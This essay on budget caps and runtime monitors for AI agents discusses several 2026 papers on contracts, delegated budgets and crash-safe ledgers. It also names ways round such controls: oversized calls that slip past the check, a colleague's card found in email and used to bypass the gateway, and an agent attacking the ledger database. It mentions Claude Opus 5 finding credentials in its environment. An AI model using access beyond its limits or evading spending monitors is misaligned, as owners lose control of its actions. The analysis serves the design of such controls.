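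Anthropic found that Claude Code, its programming agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or a person stepped in. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A better model doesn't necessarily run longer. In simulations reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model took about 40 minutes per computer task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Luna, by contrast, had been running its shop in San Francisco for five months, though alongside human staff.

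In a 45-minute run, the bucket in the example would refill by only about $3, so a total budget of $200 would be almost as strict and easier to enforce. But an owner who starts a hundred such runs a day has allowed $20,000 of spending a day, and also needs a limit across all the runs. Each run still needs its own limit, even if somebody checks the result as soon as it ends, because Knight's router did all its damage in 45 minutes.

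An agent that works for months needs both limits, and the manager may have to tighten the rate limit as she comes to trust the agent and checks it less often. If she goes from checking its orders every day to once a month, the most it can spend between checks rises from $300 to $3,200 under the same card settings. To keep that maximum at $300, she would have to cut the refill from $100 a day to about $3.33, which is too little for most office supplies.

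## What do proofs about agent budgets establish?

A daily limit or yearly budget holds only if something blocks payments that would exceed it. The monotonicity proposition doesn't establish whether anything does, because it takes the set of feasible policies as given. In 2026, several researchers published proofs that software can keep a team of agents within a budget. Their proofs concern countable quantities, such as payments and tokens, so an owner who wants to limit harm also needs an argument about how much harm those payments and tokens can cause.

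### Why a monitor can enforce a cap

A monitor is a program that sees each action an agent requests before it happens and can stop the agent. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, the policy must meet two conditions. First, the actions in a single run must be enough to tell whether that run complies. Second, a run that complies must also have complied at every earlier point, so a violation starts at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, a technical term that doesn't imply the policy makes anyone safer.

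A total budget meets both conditions. If cᵢ is the cost of the agent's i-th action and B is the budget, the policy is

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B for every n.

The monitor keeps a running total s and allows an action of cost c only if s + c ≤ B, where B is the budget. The total starts at zero and no permitted action can take it past B, so it never exceeds B. If the purchasing agent has spent €4,960 of its €5,000, the monitor allows a €40 order and refuses a €50 one, whatever the agent's goals. Rate limits and caps on holdings are safety properties too, because any violation of them also first occurs at a definite moment.

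"The agent must eventually restock the toner cupboard" is not a safety property, because the agent might always do it tomorrow, so no moment counts as the violation. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce this requirement, since stopping the agent wouldn't fill the shelves. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes monitors that can replace, suppress or insert actions, and can therefore enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor like that could insert an order for toner.

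Adding a deadline to a policy fixes when a violation occurs but doesn't make the policy enforceable. If the cupboard must be full by the end of Friday, the violation happens at midnight, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. It can enforce limits only on what it can refuse. A bank that can decline payments can enforce a spending cap, but an electricity meter that only records what the agent's machine has used can't enforce an energy cap.

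### Why a monitor can't do the same for impact

An agent's impact depends on both what it did and what would have happened without it, but a log records only what it did. Suppose the log shows that the agent ordered €800 of toner. If the manager would have placed the same order herself, the agent's impact on the company's account is zero. If she wouldn't have ordered any toner, it is €800. The log is the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses only the log must allow both orders or refuse both, and therefore can't allow exactly the runs that have a low impact.

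Security researchers face the same difficulty when they check whether a secret has leaked. Whether a published average reveals somebody's salary depends on what the average would have been if the salary had been different. So the test for a leaked secret bit, described earlier, runs the program once for each value of the bit. An owner can rerun a small program this way, but nobody can rerun the office's year without the agent.

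Researchers can estimate an average impact by comparing many runs with a control group, as in the trial of AI fundraisers. But they get the estimate after the runs have finished, so they can't use it to stop any of them.

The owner can instead cap something in the log, such as spending, and use impact ≤ gain × budget to bound the harm. But then even toner that the office would have bought anyway counts against the agent's budget.

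### Agent Contracts

Developers already use simple monitors. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compares eight popular toolkits for building agents. All eight could limit the number of rounds an agent works and stop it after a set time, but none had formal rules for dividing a budget among a team of agents. The paper opens with a report from late 2025 about a research system with four agents. Two of them got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days, which led to a bill of $47,000.

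Their remedy is a contract with seven parts, written

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

| Part | What it specifies | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | Acceptable inputs | The current stock list |
| O | The output and its minimum quality | Orders in the company's format |
| S | Skills and tools | Supplier websites and the company card |
| R | A limit for each resource | €5,000 and 2 million tokens |
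| T | Starting time and duration | One year from 1 January |
| Φ | Weighted criteria for success | Nothing out of stock for more than two days |
| Ψ | Conditions that end the contract | Any limit reached, or the manager cancels |

A monitor can enforce the limits on tools, resources and time by refusing actions. It can check whether the agent has met the success criteria but can't make the agent meet them, since stopping an agent doesn't improve its work.

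An agent may pass work on to others under contracts of their own. For every resource, the budgets it hands out must not add up to more than its own:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ ≤ R of the parent.

Ye and Tan tried the scheme in four experiments with small Gemini models.

| Experiment | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 problems, each with and without a contract | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share solved from 60.0% to 52.9% |
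| Three agents preparing a research report | 50 topics | No agent handed out more than it had, but one used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 |
| Logic puzzles under three time and effort limits | 50 puzzles | 70%, 76% and 86% solved, from the tightest limits to the loosest |
| Writing messages in a crisis | 24 scenarios | 23% fewer tokens at similar quality |

The cap on tokens probably contributed little to the 90% saving in the coding experiment. The agents under contract had a budget of 50,000 tokens and used about 3,500 on average, so few can have come near the limit. They were also limited to three rounds instead of six, and their instructions included how much budget they had left. Either difference might explain the saving, though instructions work only if the agent pays attention to them. The fall in problems solved could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out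 a real loss.

The contracts did prevent some failures. In the crisis experiment, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything. In the research experiment, report quality varied far less under contract, but most of that difference came from one disastrous report. Without that report, the variance under contract was only 1.4 times lower.

### One call can exceed the budget

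The runaway agent that used 56,000 tokens exceeded its budget by 40% before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan count this as a success for the monitor, but they concede that their system can't prevent a single large call from going over the budget. The number of tokens a call uses is known only once it has finished, so the monitor can only block later calls.

The size of this gap depends on how large a call can be and how many calls can start at once. Suppose each call can use up to 8,000 tokens, and the monitor allows another call whenever the agent has used fewer than 40,000. An agent that has used 39,999 can make one more call and reach 47,999. If it can start ten calls at once, it can reach 119,999.

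An owner can close the gap by charging each call at its maximum in advance. With m for the most that one call can use, the monitor allows a call only if

s + m ≤ B,

and gives back whatever the call didn't use. The agent then can't exceed 40,000 tokens, but it may have to stop with up to 7,999 unused. This works only if m exists and something enforces it. A model provider can cut off a reply at a set length, but some paid services reveal the price only afterwards.

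### The proof that delegated budgets add up

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves that a team of coding agents can't use more than the budget of the agent at the top. Each budget has separate limits on rounds, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs, and the proof is the same for each limit.

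Let c_A be what agent A uses itself, B_A its budget, and T_A the total used by A and everyone below it. The proof needs two rules. No agent may use more than its own budget, and every agent that delegates must satisfy

c_A + (the sum of its children's budgets) ≤ B_A.

The claim is that T_A ≤ B_A for every agent.

1. An agent with no children is responsible only for its own use, so T_A = c_A ≤ B_A.
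2. Now take an agent whose children all satisfy the claim. Its total is c_A plus its children's totals. Each child's total is at most that child's budget, so T_A is at most c_A plus the children's budgets, which the delegation rule holds to B_A.
3. Starting from the agents with no children and working upwards, the claim reaches the agent at the top.

The term c_A in the delegation rule is easy to forget. Suppose an agent with €5,000 gives two helpers budgets of €2,500 each and then spends €1,000 itself. Together, the helpers' budgets don't exceed the parent's, yet the team can spend €6,000. Talluri and colleagues start their proof with the rule that leaves out c_A. Halfway through, they find that it gives a total of c_A + B_A and replace it with the stronger rule that includes c_A.

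The correction affects the paper's worked example. The top agent has 30 rounds and 100 tool calls. It gives its three helpers 15, 10 and 5 rounds, and 50, 35 and 15 calls. These add up to 30 and 100, so under the corrected rule the top agent can't work any rounds or call any tools itself.

A program can check the delegation rule before any model starts, in time proportional to the number of agents and the links between them. Nobody knows c_A before the run, so the check has to use an amount set aside for the agent's own work. It can find a bad division before the agents spend any money, whereas a monitor that checks only during the run may find it after the money is spent.

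The other rule, that each agent stays within its own budget, is harder to guarantee. Talluri and colleagues treat it as a property of their software rather than an assumption. But their published procedure checks the budget before each round and records the tool calls only after running them. Their smallest standard budget allows 15 calls. An agent that has made 14 calls passes the check, and if its next round contains five more, the procedure runs them all, for a total of 19. The proof doesn't apply to the procedure until the software counts the requested calls before running any, which would be an easy change.

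The theorem also assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget. If the amount varies by chance, the theorem guarantees only that average use stays within the budget, and a single run may go over. Talluri and colleagues sketch a limit on how likely a large overrun is. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and at most 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each, the chance of using twice the budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and at most five such steps, the same formula limits that chance only to 33%.

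### A payment that completes after its refund

The proof by induction assumes that the ledger correctly records what the agents have spent. Zhu and Wang show how a team can overspend when messages go missing, even though every division of the budget follows the rule.

Suppose a coordinator may authorise two payments and gives agents A and B permission to make one each. B pays. A sends its payment too, but the network loses the reply. After a while the coordinator assumes that A has failed and transfers A's permission to B, which uses it to pay again. Then A's original payment goes through. The table shows the budget with such a refund and with the alternative that Zhu and Wang propose.

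| Event | Left to spend, with refund | Payments made | Left to spend, without refund | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its payment and hears nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The coordinator stops waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B asks to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0 (refused) | 1 |
| A's payment goes through | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Waiting longer wouldn't solve the problem. When the coordinator gives up, A's payment may have failed, or it may be on its way with the reply delayed. A refund is safe only if the payment failed, and the coordinator can't tell whether it did, however long it has waited.

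Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain action charged. Before a payment leaves, the ledger sets aside the most it could cost and puts that amount in quarantine. Three things can take it out:

- A genuine receipt shows what the payment cost. The ledger records that amount as spent and releases the rest.
- The gateway, the program that every payment must pass through, certifies that it never accepted the payment and has blocked it from now on. The ledger then releases the full amount. The block matters because a delayed request could otherwise arrive after the certificate.
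- An administrator writes the amount off, and nobody can spend it again.

At every moment, including just after a crash, the entries satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued.

Suppose a payment agent has a budget of €500 and has spent €100. It sends a payment of up to €120 and gets no reply, so the ledger shows €280 available. If a receipt for €110 arrives, the unused €10 is released and the agent has €290 available. If no reply comes, the €120 stays unavailable permanently, even if the payment never happened.

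Zhu and Wang prove that if two agents can't contact each other and have one payment left between them, no rule can both let either agent pay immediately and ensure that they never make two payments. Under a rule that lets either pay immediately, an agent that gets the only bill has to pay it. If both get bills, each sees exactly what it would have seen alone, so both pay. The owner therefore has to assign the payment to one of them beforehand or accept that an agent may sometimes have to wait.

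### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested their design with model checking, in which a program goes through every situation that a small version of a system can reach. Their main model had two agents and two units of budget. The program checked 16,592 distinct situations and found no violation. When they changed the rules to allow a refund after a timeout, it found an unsafe sequence within a few steps. A second, smaller model covered agents that divide a budget and later merge what remains.

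The central step of the proof rules out a unit being in two places at once. The main model can't represent such a unit because it gives each unit exactly one location by design. The second model can, but it has only 21 situations. For larger teams, the evidence is the written proof, which no program has checked in full.

Zhu and Wang also built a working version from two programs, one for the ledger and one for the gateway, each with its own database. They ran it through ten planned sequences of events and killed a program nine times, for example just before or just after it saved a payment. A separate checker found no violation in any of the ten, and it caught a version they deliberately broke by adding the refund. The tests included no transfers of budget between ledgers, no merging, no AI model and no real payment company. They are good evidence that the design survives badly timed crashes,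 but they can't show how often a real bank would leave an amount in quarantine.

### What the proofs take for granted

Zhu and Wang list nine assumptions. Ye and Tan state fewer, as do Talluri and colleagues, but the kind of cap they describe depends on much the same conditions, which can be reduced to four.

Complete mediation requires every payment to go through the gateway. If the payment agent finds a colleague's card number in an old email and uses it, the ledger still records gateway payments correctly but omits what the agent spends on the card. The credentials that Claude Opus 5 found in its working environment were a gap of this kind.

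The proof also depends on an accurate meter. A model provider's usage report may leave out hidden tokens, cancelled replies or taxes, and the proof then covers the reported amount instead of the eventual bill. Zhu and Wang classify recipients by how far an owner can rely on them. Some will confirm what happened to a payment and refuse duplicates, but others only issue receipts, so an unanswered payment may stay in quarantine for ever. If the only record is the agent's own report, the ledger can add up without proving anything about real spending.

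A firm spending limit requires a known, enforced maximum charge for every action. Zhu and Wang say that if a provider can charge more than the reserved amount, the system can't guarantee a limit for that provider. The owner can reserve a larger amount, avoid the provider, or monitor the bills without a firm limit.

Finally, the people and programs that run the ledger have to be trustworthy. The proof covers crashes and lost messages, but not a corrupted database, a stolen signing key, or a mistake by whoever issues the budget. If the manager accidentally grants the payment agent €500 twice, the agent can spend €1,000 even though both ledgers are correct.

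These conditions may fail if the agent is good enough at attacking them, for example by getting into the ledger's database. An owner therefore has to test the gateway against an agent that is trying to get around it.

### A correct ledger, bounded spending and bounded harm

People can mean three very different things when they say that someone has proved a budget safe, as the example of the payment agent with €500 shows.

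The weakest claim is that the ledger is correct, meaning that its entries always add up to €500 and no crash, retry or repeated message creates an extra euro. To prove this, Zhu and Wang assume that grants are genuine, that a crash can't leave a record half-written, and that each decision counts only once. They assume nothing about the bank, so the claim can be true even if €2,000 leaves the company's account through another card.

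A stronger claim is that the agent's outside spending is bounded. Completed payments, plus the most that uncertain ones could cost, never exceed €500. This requires the further conditions about mediation, metering and maximum charges. Zhu and Wang prove the claim for payments that pass through the gateway, which is the strongest result in any of these proofs. Their result resembles a bank's guarantee on a prepaid card, extended to a team of agents whose messages may be lost.

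A proof that an agent will stay within its budget doesn't show that the harm it can do is bounded, which is what the owner usually wants to know. Suppose the agent pays a €20 fee to cancel the company's fire insurance, and a fire then does €300,000 of damage. The policy would have covered all but the first €1,000, so the cancellation costs the company €299,000, or nearly €15,000 for each euro of the fee. The payment went through the gateway, the charge was correct, and the agent still had most of its budget left.

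Talluri and colleagues write that their bound on resources "functionally bounds blast radius" because an agent can't run away. This holds for harms that grow with use, such as a large bill or an endless loop, but a coding agent could still delete the customer database with one of its 15 permitted tool calls. Zhu and Wang are more cautious and warn that a ledger in good order doesn't show that the agent chose a good action, paid a fair price or picked the right recipient.

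Their scheme has a separate budget line for units of risk, and a limit on that line would block the €20 cancellation if the gateway charged it the full possible harm of €299,000. But the proof assumes a known maximum charge, so somebody would have to know the most harm each action could do. The owner needs the same knowledge for the gain in impact ≤ gain × budget, and the proof takes it as given.

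A limit on what the agent does also does not cover harm from what it fails to do. Suppose the insurance premium of €350 falls due while the ledger shows only €280 available, because €120 is in quarantine for a payment that never happened. The gateway correctly refuses the premium and the policy lapses. If the company's bookkeeper would have paid the premium had there been no agent, the loss from a later fire is part of the agent's impact, even though the agent spent nothing.
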